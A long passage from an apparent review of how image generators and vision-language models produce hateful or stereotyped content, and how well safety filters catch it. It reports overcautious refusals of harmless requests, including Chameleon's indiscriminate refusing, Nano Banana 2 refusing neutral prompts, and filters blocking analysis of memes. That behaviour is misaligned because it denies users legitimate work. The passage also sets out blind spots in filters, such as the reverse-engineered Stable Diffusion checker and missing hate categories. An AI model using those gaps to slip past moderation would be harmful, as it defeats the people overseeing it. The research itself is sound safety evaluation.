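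Leng and colleagues also tested a different explanation, that a language model makes a vague prompt more toxic as it fills in the details. When they asked three of the generators to rephrase the long prompts, average toxicity fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247. Janus Pro, which generated the most unsafe images from these prompts, produced the least toxic versions. The result doesn't support this explanation, though rewriting on request may differ from what happens inside the model when it generates an image.

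A more basic limit is that the study's labeller is weak at detecting hate, one of the five categories. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 4.3% of the images that people judged hateful.

In their own study, Giakoumoglou and colleagues used a language model to turn news captions into harmful prompts, ran the prompts through five open diffusion models with external filters off, and had at least four people rate each image. The table gives the results for prompts that asked for hate, with 50 images per model. The last column is an automatic score for how well the images matched the prompts and how good they looked.

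| Generator | Judged hateful | Match and quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 70% | 0.88 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62% | 0.63 |
| Juggernaut-XL | 36% | 0.59 |
| AbsoluteReality | 32% | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 28% | 0.13 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. This is the most direct evidence that better generators produce more hateful pictures. It happened because the prompts asked for hate, nothing blocked them, and the better models follow instructions more closely. Two of the three weaker models, Juggernaut-XL and AbsoluteReality, are community versions that their makers advertise for sexual content, but this did not make them produce more hateful images. The prompts called for overt hostility, often with recognisable symbols, so the table does not measure compositional hate. The eight annotators, all Greek, also agreed less about hate than about nudity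 or gore, and the percentages include images that they rated only mildly hateful.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 is the worst model in this table, although the same family looked safest to Leng and colleagues. Janus Pro had the highest unsafe score on the long prompts, but on TwoHamsters it had a better defence rate than Stable Diffusion 3.5 because it more often failed to draw both concepts. Risk plausibly rises with a model's skill at the kind of prompt being tested. Stable Diffusion 3.5 handles plain scene descriptions well but 4chan slang badly, so a ranking based on one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

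Broader benchmarks only modestly support a general link between capability and risky output. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from TwoHamsters, tested eight open models on 6,432 risky prompts, with two attempts at each. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky image for 79% of the prompts and Stable Diffusion 3 for 92%. However, the benchmark has no hate category, and it excludes prompts that failed to produce the intended content on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, so some of the increase comes from how the prompts were selected. PixArt, a stronger generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4, was an exception to the trend. It produced explicit sexual content for only 21% of the relevant prompts but weapons and conflict for 93%, which suggests that developers can weaken the link for the content they worry about most.

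*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a model's drawing ability and its rate of harmful images. The paper calls this correlation strong, but with only four models, one of that size could easily be chance. The calculation also seems to use only the results for text prompts. The paper's table gives each model's average over all the image tasks it supports, including editing, and with those averages the correlation is about −0.28.

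### Using the same understanding to refuse

A language model that can work out what a combination means could, in principle, refuse to draw it, but open generators mostly have no way to do so. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 2,939 malicious requests. Eight open models that generate both text and images refused none of the unsafe requests for images. Janus Pro refused 39.8% of the harmful requests for text, so it had some ability to recognise and refuse them. Its image requests went through a separate process, which Peng and colleagues argue makes refusal structurally difficult.

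Training a language model to generate images may also weaken its existing tendency to refuse harmful requests. Peng and colleagues gave 630 harmful text prompts to the language model Qwen2.5-7B and measured the probability that its answer would begin with a word typical of a refusal. That probability was 94%. It fell to 17% in Tar-7B and less than 0.01% in Bagel, two image generators built on Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts contained no pictures, so difficulty in reading images can't explain the drop.

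Commercial systems show that capable models need not be especially unsafe. In Lee and colleagues' tests, 26.4% of GPT-5's responses to risky text prompts for images were harmful, compared with 44.0% of Gemini 2.5's and between 42.6% and 73.1% for the open models. When the two commercial systems refused an image request, the surrounding service blocked it or returned an error, and the model itself never declined in words. Protection is weaker for images than for text. GPT-5's rate was 6.2% when the request and the answer were both text, and 34.8% when the task was to combine two pictures into a harmful one.

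Following an instruction and detecting why the result would offend are also different skills. When Zhang and colleagues examined FLUX.1's internal calculations, they found signs of where each object was in the scene, but no separate sign of the harmful meaning. Lee and colleagues asked models to judge whether their own outputs were unsafe, and most agreed with outside judges only about 60% of the time. In some cases, a model produced a harmful image and then identified it as harmful.

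A service can have a language model check the whole request before it reaches the generator, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Images 2.5. That model has to catch harmful combinations without blocking everything that resembles one. Chameleon, an open model that Peng and colleagues tested, refused at least 93% of harmful questions about pictures. But it scored only 24.5% on a standard test of ordinary questions about pictures, compared with 83.8% for Bagel, and Peng and colleagues attributed the low score to indiscriminate refusal.

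## Hateful captions and stereotypes that models supply themselves

Many of the tests above prompted image generators for something harmful. Models can also produce harmful content that the prompt didn't ask for. A VLM asked for a joke about a picture may write a racist one, and an image generator asked for a furniture mover may draw a man every time. The stereotype is much milder than the racist joke, and few experiments connect the two.

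### Describing a hateful meme, then continuing it

Ma and colleagues collected 12,775 answers to questions about 39 hateful memes. For the 34 memes from the Anti-Defamation League, they asked every question twice, once with the meme's name and once without it. Three members of the team rated each answer from 1 to 5 for informativeness (how much relevant detail it gave) and soundness (how accurate and consistent it was). For questions without the name, the seven models' averages ranged from 3.09 to 3.87 for informativeness and from 3.68 to 4.07 for soundness.

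The models could usually explain a meme, but the ratings did not measure whether they treated it as hateful. Some answers called the Happy Merchant "a playful way to make light of certain cultural or social stereotypes", and no model refused any question. None of the raters belonged to the groups the memes attack, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation.

The team then gave the same memes to four of the models, the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA and ShareGPT4V. They asked for hate speech, a joke or a slogan based on each meme, and collected 100 responses for each combination of meme, model and task. They scored the responses with Perspective API, a free Google tool that rates text from 0 to 1 for toxicity and for attacks on identity. They counted anything above 0.7 as harmful.

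About 40% of the hate-speech responses passed that mark for toxicity, and about 20% passed it for identity attacks. For jokes and slogans, the paper puts the harmful share at "more than 10%" in one place and "approaching 10%" in another. The 40% figure seems to describe the smaller models. LLaVA 7B was at roughly that level, but the two 13B models rarely passed the mark, so the average over all four must have been lower.

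The jokes and slogans matter more here because those requests contained no hateful instruction. The models refused 5% to 28% of the requests for hate speech, depending on the model, and none of the requests for jokes or slogans.

A model can explain a meme correctly and still write another joke about the same target, because both tasks draw on the same knowledge. A VLM writes text that fits the picture and the instruction. To refuse instead, it needs training that connects hateful pictures with refusals, but these models seem to have learned to refuse mainly based on how a request is worded. All three tasks used the same pictures, yet only the words "hate speech" led to refusals. The larger models refused to write hate speech more often than the smaller ones but were no better at refusing to write jokes.

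Better understanding of a meme did not reliably lead to more refusals either. LLaVA 13B refused 41% of the hate-speech requests based on the Bowlcut, a hairstyle that some white supremacists use to celebrate the mass murderer Dylann Roof, but only 3% of those based on Moon Man, a racist character. Yet its explanations of the Bowlcut were the least sound of any meme family (3.20), and its explanations of Moon Man were much better (3.93). This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just six meme families.

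Models may also produce hateful content because they mistake a hateful meme for light-hearted fun and so don't refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues found that somewhat newer VLMs still tend to miss irony and context in hateful memes.

All seven models date from 2023. Ma and colleagues left out commercial systems because these often refused to respond, so the results describe early open models with little safety training.

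### What a toxicity score measures in a joke

Perspective was built to find rude comments in online discussions. Its makers count a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study the tool and argue that it was never fit for many of these uses, including measuring hate speech.

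The biggest problem with using Perspective to score jokes about memes is that it analyzes only text, so it cannot detect a caption that is harmless alone but hateful under the Happy Merchant image. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it also systematically misses hate that depends on background knowledge. Ma and colleagues themselves describe the scores as a measure of explicit hatefulness.

Other errors raise the count. In early tests by Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, the tool scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic just because it named an identity. Perspective has also labelled replies to hate as hateful, so it might count a slogan that condemned an antisemitic meme as harmful. The 10% figure probably underestimates the share of jokes that would make a hateful meme, but it is hard to be sure without human labels for the responses.

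The 0.7 threshold is also arbitrary. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object, and Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, so nobody will be able to repeat the measurement after that date.

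### Newer tests of jokes and captions

In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models add stereotypes to jokes that begin innocently. They took stereotypical jokes from Reddit, removed the punchlines, and kept 10,000 set-ups that contained no stereotype. Six open language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, wrote five endings for each. A specialised classifier labelled 54.9% of the resulting jokes as stereotypical, and a general language model used as a judge labelled 57.8% as stereotypical.

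The classifier labelled 70.9% of the jokes toxic, while the language model labelled 34.6% toxic. Changing the scorer can therefore double the measured toxicity rate for the same jokes, which is another reason not to rely on Ma and colleagues' 10% figure.

Dogra and colleagues used a humour model trained on Reddit votes to pick the funniest of the five endings. Among the endings it picked, stereotypical jokes scored up to 7% higher on average than the others. A service that wrote several captions and showed the user the top-rated one could therefore favour stereotypes without anyone intending it. The 55% rate does not apply to ordinary joke requests, though, because every set-up came from a joke that originally had a stereotypical punchline, and a stereotype may have been the only obvious way to finish some of them.

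A test of finished memes gave a much lower figure. *From Perception to Punchline* (2025) presents a VLM that writes memes from user-supplied tags. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked every meme and rated 3.3% as high-risk. That category includes political sensitivity as well as offence to a culture, so the share of hateful memes is unknown. In one of the two published examples, the user had supplied tags that included "hate" and "dark". In the other, the model wrongly matched an actor's photograph with a political figure and a sensitive religious theme.

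Memes also seem to make models less cautious about requests that are harmful in themselves. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, paired real memes with harmful and harmless instructions to make 50,430 test items. Models gave more harmful responses and refused less often when an instruction came with a meme than when it was text alone. All three studies are from 2025, so they don't cover the models that most people use now.

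### Stereotyped defaults in pictures

An image generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open, such as a person's sex, race or age. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often it does so with a stereotype. The prompts are based on two older datasets of sentence pairs, in which one sentence matches a stereotype and the other contradicts it. A language model turned each pair into three prompts for the same scene. In one example, the neutral prompt asks for a mover helping with a relocation, the stereotype prompt asks for a man doing this, and the anti-stereotype prompt asks for a woman.

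The team ran each prompt three times on Qwen-Image, an open generator, and two VLMs rated how strongly each picture showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. If $s_n$, $s_s$ and $s_a$ are the scores for the neutral, stereotype and anti-stereotype pictures, the lean is

$$\Delta=|s_n-s_a|-|s_n-s_s|.$$

A positive lean means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype picture. The team kept a scene if its average lean was positive according to either VLM, which left 1,831 of 4,705 scenes.

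They then had a VLM judge whether each picture showed the stereotypical attribute, the opposite one or neither. The VLM was not shown which prompt had produced the picture. Qwen-Image's neutral pictures showed the stereotype 52% of the time and the opposite 5%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 37% and 3.5%. Both sets of figures are inflated because the team had selected scenes for which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. On newly generated pictures, 61.2% of a sample of kept scenes leaned that way, compared with 8.7% of rejected ones, which implies about 29% of all 4,705 candidate scenes.

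Human raters also found these defaults, so automatic judging alone doesn't explain them. Twelve volunteers rated the pictures for 100 of the kept scenes and gave the neutral ones an average of 3.17, much closer to the stereotype pictures (3.78) than to the anti-stereotype ones (1.60).

Three other generators showed similar defaults on the neutral prompts.

| Generator | Stereotype score (0–5) | Pictures that matched the prompt | Requests that returned a picture |
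|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 3.22 | 77.9% | 100% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98.2% | 78.8% |

GPT Image 2 had the highest score even though the team chose the scenes for Qwen-Image's defaults, so following prompts well does not remove stereotypes. But the differences between models are small, and how high the scores are depends on the judge. A third VLM, InternVL3, gave scores about half as high on a subset of the scenes, but still placed GPT Image 2 and Qwen-Image in the top two.

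The next table breaks down Qwen-Image's results by type of stereotype. To make the leans comparable, it divides each average by its standard deviation. The last column gives the share of neutral pictures in which the first VLM, Qwen3-VL, saw neither attribute. (Race appears twice because the two source datasets define it differently.)

| Type | Scenes | Lean, Qwen3-VL | Lean, Gemma-4 | Neither attribute visible |
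|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 698 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 34% |
| Gender | 370 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 27% |
| Race | 428 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 52% |
| Religion | 67 | 0.83 | −0.07 | 55% |
| Age | 37 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 39% |
| Physical appearance | 14 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 38% |
| Nationality | 35 | 0.58 | −0.37 | 86% |
| Sexual orientation | 25 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 91% |
| Socioeconomic status | 73 | 0.50 | −0.22 | 72% |
| Disability | 18 | 0.45 | −0.09 | 87% |
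| Race or colour | 66 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 50% |

Among the larger groups, only profession and gender show a clear lean with both VLMs. The results for nationality, sexual orientation, socioeconomic status and disability are weak evidence for or against a lean, because pictures rarely show these traits clearly.

Users can't always correct a model's default by stating what they want. In scenes where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When asked for the opposite, it still drew the stereotype in 31% of pictures. Stable Diffusion 3 had a wider gap, at 96% and 38%. Dai and colleagues did not run this test on GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2.

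They also tried to weaken the defaults by having a language model rewrite the neutral prompts. Their measure, which goes up to 100, gives credit to pictures that fit the prompt and more credit if they also show less of the stereotype. Qwen-Image started at 27.4. Rewriting without information about the stereotype gave 26.6, while telling the rewriter which stereotype to avoid raised the score to 36.0. An automatic search identified the relevant stereotype for 40% of prompts and raised the score to only 30.3. A developer would therefore need to know in advance which stereotype a prompt was likely to trigger. Even the gain from full information is uncertain, because in InternVL3's ratings stereotyping also fell but the combined score did not improve significantly.

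### What missing pictures do to the comparison

Nano Banana 2 has the lowest stereotype score, but it returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, even though the prompts were neutral. The share was 44.0% for race prompts, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for profession. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 0.3% of requests. Nano Banana 2 refused some prompts on every attempt, including one about a bartender who had just taken an order.

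As a result, the averages cover different sets of prompts. Nano Banana 2's leaves out many of the race prompts that the other models had to answer. If the missing pictures would have had an average score of $m$, its score on the full set would be

$$0.788\times 3.163+0.212\times m.$$

With the missing pictures included, Nano Banana 2's average score could be anywhere from 2.49, if none of them showed a stereotype, to 3.55, if all of them were extreme cases. The other three models' averages all fall within that range. Nano Banana 2 would match Stable Diffusion 3 if its missing pictures averaged 3.42, and GPT Image 2 if they averaged 4.68.

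Restricting the comparison to prompts that every model answered helps, up to a point. On 297 scenes for which all four returned at least one picture, Nano Banana 2 again had the lowest score, 2.87 against 3.11 for Stable Diffusion 3. InternVL3 reversed the order of those two. This comparison also excludes the 245 scenes that Nano Banana 2 refused on all three attempts, so it can't show what the model would have drawn for them. Nor does a refusal show that the model would have avoided the stereotype. (Dai and colleagues used a preview version through Google's developer service, and the current app may behave differently.)

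### Questions that need a picture to be offensive

A model can also supply bias by agreeing with a loaded question. In *MDIT-Bench*, Jin, Qi and colleagues (2025) use the term "dual-implicit toxicity" for prejudice that is apparent only when the picture and the text are combined. One of their examples asks whether the subject of a picture is suited to picking cotton, which is harmless if the photograph shows a farming robot but racist if it shows Black people.

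The benchmark has 112,873 questions of this sort, each with five possible answers. One rejects the prejudice, one accepts it, and one hides the prejudiced statement between two acceptable sentences. The other two check whether the model understood the question and the picture. Jin and colleagues compared the results with an easier set based on hateful tweets, where the offence is more obvious. Guessing would score 20% on both. The team tested the commercial models on a random sample.

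| Model | Easier questions | Dual-implicit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 43.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| CogVLM2 | 83.4% | 18.1% |

Most of the 13 models did much worse on the dual-implicit questions, while human evaluators picked out the toxic answers in a sample with 98% accuracy. But wrong answers don't always show prejudice, since LLaVA-1.5 often chose the options that test understanding, and some models may have preferred the answer with the hidden statement because it was longer.

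The pictures also mattered less than the definition suggests. Qwen2-VL 7B still scored 59.1% without them, 8 points lower than with them, probably because the wording of the answers often reveals the prejudice. About 43% of the questions concern subcultures or what the benchmark calls "negative cognition", which includes topics such as bad habits and animal protection. The models are from 2023 and 2024. They chose from prepared answers, so the scores don't measure how often a model would write something prejudiced itself.

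### From a stereotyped default to a hateful meme

A hateful meme attacks or demeans people by itself, while a stereotyped default is a pattern across many pictures. One picture of a male mover demeans nobody, and the problem appears only when a generator hardly ever draws a woman in that job. Some of the contrasts in IMPLICIT-Bench have little to do with hate. For example, its largest category, professions, includes a "smart" and a "dumb" chess player, with "smart" as the stereotype.

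Defaults could still contribute to hateful memes. If a generator tends to draw people of one nationality as poor, a mild joke about money could become an insult when someone adds it to the picture. None of these studies tested that. Dai and colleagues added no captions, Dogra and colleagues used no pictures, and Ma and colleagues started with memes that were already hateful.

In a direct test, researchers would ask a model for complete memes about different groups, using neutral requests that were otherwise identical. Bhaskar and colleagues varied the group in this way to test detectors. People, including members of the groups shown, would then judge each picture and caption together. Researchers could also keep a caption fixed and replace the stereotyped picture with one that avoids the stereotype. If fewer people then found the meme demeaning, the model's default stereotype would have contributed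 to the hate.

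## What each safety filter examines and what it leaves out

A filter can let a hateful picture through because it has no category for hate, or because it has one but misclassifies the picture. An operator can fix the first problem by adding another filter, but the second calls for a better model. Published scores often combine both kinds of failure, so it helps to know what a filter receives and computes before looking at how much it catches.

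### Prompt filters

A prompt filter receives only the text of the request. One common design turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its content, and compares it with the embeddings of prompts that the operator has already marked as unsafe. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives the general rule. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of unsafe prompts, $e(p)$ the embedding of a new prompt $p$, and $d$ the distance between two embeddings. The filter rejects $p$ when

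$$\min_{p^*\in\mathcal{P}} d\bigl(e(p),e(p^*)\bigr)<\tau,$$

so a request only has to come close to one item on the list. A larger $\tau$ catches more paraphrases and also blocks more innocent requests on the same subjects. A request for a hateful combination of harmless things may not come close to anything on the list unless someone has thought to add that combination.

Other prompt filters are classifiers trained on labelled text, and several of them cover hate. Google's first ShieldGemma models, which process only text, have categories for hate and harassment, according to AIKosh's *ShieldGemma-2b* (2025), an entry in the Indian government's catalogue of AI models. OpenAI's moderation service, a free tool that developers can build into their own products, also has categories for hate and harassment. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the service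 a score of 0.790 for hate in text. The score is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

To train an earlier version to distinguish hateful from harmless text, OpenAI wrote sentences of the form "X is selfish" and replaced X with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a blanket, which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the average score on hateful text from 0.417 to 0.551. In a meme, though, the picture often takes the place of X, and a text filter that reads only "they are selfish" can't tell whether "they" refers to people or objects.

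A language model can infer more from a prompt than either of these designs can. If a request to ChatGPT Images 2.5 names both halves of a hateful combination, the language model that checks it has enough information to work out that the result would be hateful. The best single filter in Zhang and colleagues' test of concept pairs also read only the prompt, though it raised many false alarms. Prompt filters don't examine uploaded photographs, and they can't detect a stereotype that the generator adds by itself.

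### The generator's own refusals

A conversational generator can use the whole exchange with the user, including uploaded pictures, but it doesn't compute a separate score for hate. Safety training makes it more likely to refuse some kinds of request. Which kinds it covers depends on the examples the developer used, and outsiders have no list of categories to check. Coverage can also be uneven. The models in Ma and colleagues' study sometimes refused to write hate speech about a meme but never refused to joke about it.

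*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post about OpenAI's rules for images, describes two of the choices behind such training. Before the company had clear guidelines, its model refused requests to make a person look heavier or to make their eyes "look more Asian", which implied that these traits were inherently offensive. OpenAI also decided against a complete ban on swastikas and similar symbols, because they appear in educational and cultural material, and is working on ways to refuse only harmful uses.

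A rule about how a symbol is used is harder to apply than a ban on the symbol, because the model has to infer what the picture is for, and a single request may contain little evidence of that. The generator also cannot control captions that people add after the picture leaves the service.

### Image classifiers that compare embeddings

An image classifier receives a picture, either an upload or the generator's output, and usually nothing else. Developers built many of the older ones on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million pictures and their captions to give a matching picture and caption similar embeddings. The embedding of a nude photograph should therefore be close to the embedding of the word "nudity". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

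$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Stable Diffusion's safety checker is a simple example. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code how the version released with Stable Diffusion 1.4 operates. It stores the embeddings $c_1,\dots,c_{17}$ of 17 unwanted concepts, each with its own threshold $t_i$, and blocks a picture $x$ if

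$$\cos\bigl(e(x),c_i\bigr)>t_i\quad\text{for at least one } i.$$

Three more embeddings represent depictions of children. If a picture is close to any of these, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds, which makes it stricter.

The developers had published the concepts only as numbers, to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues compared those numbers with the embeddings of a long list of candidate words. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern sex or nudity, so the checker has no concept for violence or hate. This is probably the main reason it caught none of Zhang and colleagues' unsafe combinations.

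Even for sexual content, closeness between embeddings is only a rough guide. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 images, none of them explicit. It blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

Q16, another classifier built on CLIP, compares each picture with two embeddings, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative images, and chooses the closer one. According to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), Q16's developers started with sentences like "This image is negative", then adjusted their embeddings until they best separated 2,941 labelled images of subjects such as harm, inequality and degradation. Q16 has no hate category, but its negative category overlaps with hate, so it can flag a hateful picture without indicating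 what is wrong with it.

Both classifiers reduce the picture to a single list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP, which produces the embedding, learned from captions that mostly describe the most noticeable things in a picture. An ordinary photograph of someone from the targeted group therefore gets much the same embedding as any other ordinary photograph. If the hate comes from a caption in the accompanying post, the classifiers never receive that caption.

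### How classifiers did on plain hate

*UnsafeBench* was the first broad comparison of image classifiers, and it is now mainly of historical interest. Qu, Shen and colleagues labelled about 10,000 web and AI-made images and sorted the unsafe ones into 11 categories. Three of the eight classifiers they tested, including Stable Diffusion's checker, did not cover hate.

The other five covered hate, but not well. Q16 had the best F1 score for hate, 0.533, followed by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that reads images, with 0.423. Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the test images were hateful, and that about 43% of Q16's flags and 28% of GPT-4V's were correct. If 1% of the images were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, about 4% of Q16's flags would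 be correct.

Both models also scored lower on AI-made images than on images from the web. Q16's F1 for hate was 0.641 on web images and 0.336 on AI-made ones, while GPT-4V's was 0.556 on web images and 0.254 on AI-made ones. F1 also falls when hateful images are rarer, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in how common they were in the two sets. The two models together missed 58 hateful images, some of which showed well-known symbols, including a tattooed swastika and the Happy Merchant.

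*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later tested six classifiers on even more obvious material: 23 images that each displayed a slur or a hateful slang term, and 39 images of hate symbols. The table shows the share that each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Written hate speech (23 images) | Hate symbols (39 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2% | 23.1% |
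| Microsoft multimodal moderation | 21.7% | 43.6% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% |
| Microsoft image moderation | 0% | 12.8% |
| OpenAI Omni | 4.3% | 2.6% |

Omni, the model behind OpenAI's moderation service, flagged one image in each group. It has no hate category for images, so Qu and colleagues counted any flag, and the low count mostly reflects the missing category. Microsoft's image moderation service does have a hate category, so the 34 of 39 symbols it missed were classification errors.

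The Stable Diffusion checker's 65.2% detection rate is odd because all its concepts are sexual. CLIP may place some written slurs close to sexual vocabulary. The checker caught far fewer of the symbols, and the higher rate is a coincidence that operators can't safely rely on.

The test included no harmless images, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100% in both columns. Q16's results on *UnsafeBench* suggest that it is more selective, but that it still flags too many harmless images for a platform where hate is rare. VLMs varied widely on the same images. GPT-4o flagged all 62, while the open model LLaVA-Next flagged 8.7% of the written hate speech and 43.6% of the symbols. On pictures with hidden hate messages, none of the six classifiers had an overall accuracy above 0.245.

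### Which current image filters cover hate

OpenAI's moderation service checks pictures for self-harm, sexual content and violence, but still not for hate or harassment, which OpenAI's current developer guide marks as "Text only". A picture sent without text automatically gets a hate score of 0, whether or not it is hateful. If the caption is sent with the picture, the hate score applies only to the caption. OpenAI also advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

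The service's model dates from September 2024, and in June 2026 OpenAI reported its accuracy only for text. The missing category probably explains why the service caught so few of the hateful images in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' study. Leng and colleagues' unsafe scores came mainly from this service, so they probably reflect very little hate, except in pictures that were also violent or sexual.

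Google's image filter has a similar gap. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) presents a model with 4 billion parameters that receives one picture and one written rule, and answers whether the picture breaks the rule. Leaving aside two tuning constants, its score is

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})},$$

where $P(\text{Yes})$ and $P(\text{No})$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The operator chooses the score at which to block a picture.

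The built-in rules cover sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content, but not hate, which Google's text-only version covered. The F1 scores on Google's own test were between 85.0% and 93.7% for these three categories, and they don't measure how well the model detects hate. Operators can write their own rule against hate, but Google did not train the model on one. Google also instructed the model during training that its decision "should not include any interpretation outside of the safety policy". A rule would therefore have to spell out much that human readers take for granted, such as which stereotype a picture alludes to.

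Adding a rule about hate to ShieldGemma 2 would not fix two other limitations. Its developers state that harm arising from the combination of a picture and the words printed on it is beyond the model's scope. This gap matters even more for memes than the missing rule. They also designed the model for single pictures, so it can't follow a hateful story across several.

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) lists "Hate, Humiliation, Harassment" first among its nine categories. The LlavaGuard model receives a picture and a written policy, and returns a rating, a category and a short explanation. Operators can change the policy to suit their own rules or local law. To teach the model to respond to such changes, Helff and colleagues took unsafe training images, declared the relevant category permitted, and changed the label to safe.

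On 824 test images, the larger version of LlavaGuard had a recall of 91.4% and a precision of 88.0% across all categories. Recall was 45.2% for OpenAI's service and 0.56% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, an older Meta filter. The comparison favours LlavaGuard, whose training images came from the same collection and had labels based on the same policy. OpenAI's service has no image category for some of the content, and Meta designed its filter for conversations about pictures rather than for pictures alone. The low scores of these two filters therefore don't show how well they classify the material they cover.

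LlavaGuard missed more than half of Zhang and colleagues' unsafe concept pairs, even though it has broad categories and a written policy to apply. A policy against demeaning people offers little guidance when animals represent the people.

### Models that judge prompt and picture together

Llama Guard 4, Meta's current filter of this kind, examines a conversation's text and any pictures together. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it has 12 billion parameters, and its default categories include hate, which covers negative stereotypes as well as attacks on protected groups. It labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, gives the category violated. In principle, it could flag an innocent photograph paired with an instruction to add an insulting caption.

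It is poorly suited to checking finished memes. Meta did not design it to classify pictures without text, has optimised it for English, and does not support its use on pictures made by generative AI. An operator could use it to check an uploaded photograph and the user's request, but would need another filter for the generator's output. It would still label that output, but Meta offers no assurance that the label would be accurate.

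OpenAI's image service also examines the parts of a request together. In April 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card listed text classifiers for requests, image classifiers for uploaded pictures, and a final check on the output. The September card for Images 2.5 also listed a combined analysis of uploads and prompts to catch malicious edits. OpenAI may have added this check or only described it more fully. It trained the monitor, a multimodal model, to reason about a prompt's intent and OpenAI's policies.

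The published results don't show whether this helps catch hateful content. Images 2.0 and both Images 2.5 models had the same miss rate on OpenAI's hate prompts, 0.36%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but the rounded percentages would fit about 560 prompts and two misses for each model. A test of that size could easily fail to detect an improvement.

The share of hate prompts that ended in a harmless image rose from 82.7% for Images 2.0 to 87.7% and 89.5% for the newer models, while blocks became less common. The card has a separate row for extremism, where misses fell from 2.56% to zero, but that drop could reflect a single miss among 39 prompts. OpenAI gives no separate figure for compositional hate, in which each part of the picture is harmless, so the miss rate there could be much higher than the overall rate. The figures also describe the previous generator, since OpenAI's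 *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6.

Google's model cards give rules for use and describe testing in general terms. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* prohibits building the model into systems that engage in "sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities". Google DeepMind's card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, an image generator, mentions a range of evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output. The ban on hateful use is a rule for customers, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.36%, which measures what got through.

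### When a separate check comes first

A joint model that runs after separate text and picture filters can catch hateful memes they missed, but it can't restore harmless memes they have already blocked. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, argue that such early blocks often kept a capable model from assessing the meme.

Selvanayagam and Kurti gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, with the text of each caption, and asked it to analyse the picture, then the text, then the two together before labelling the meme. The model refused to process 144 of them. They then sent those 144 pictures again, without the separate text and with a neutral request to analyse the image. The model refused 72 a second time. They attributed those refusals to a picture filter and the other 72 to a text filter.

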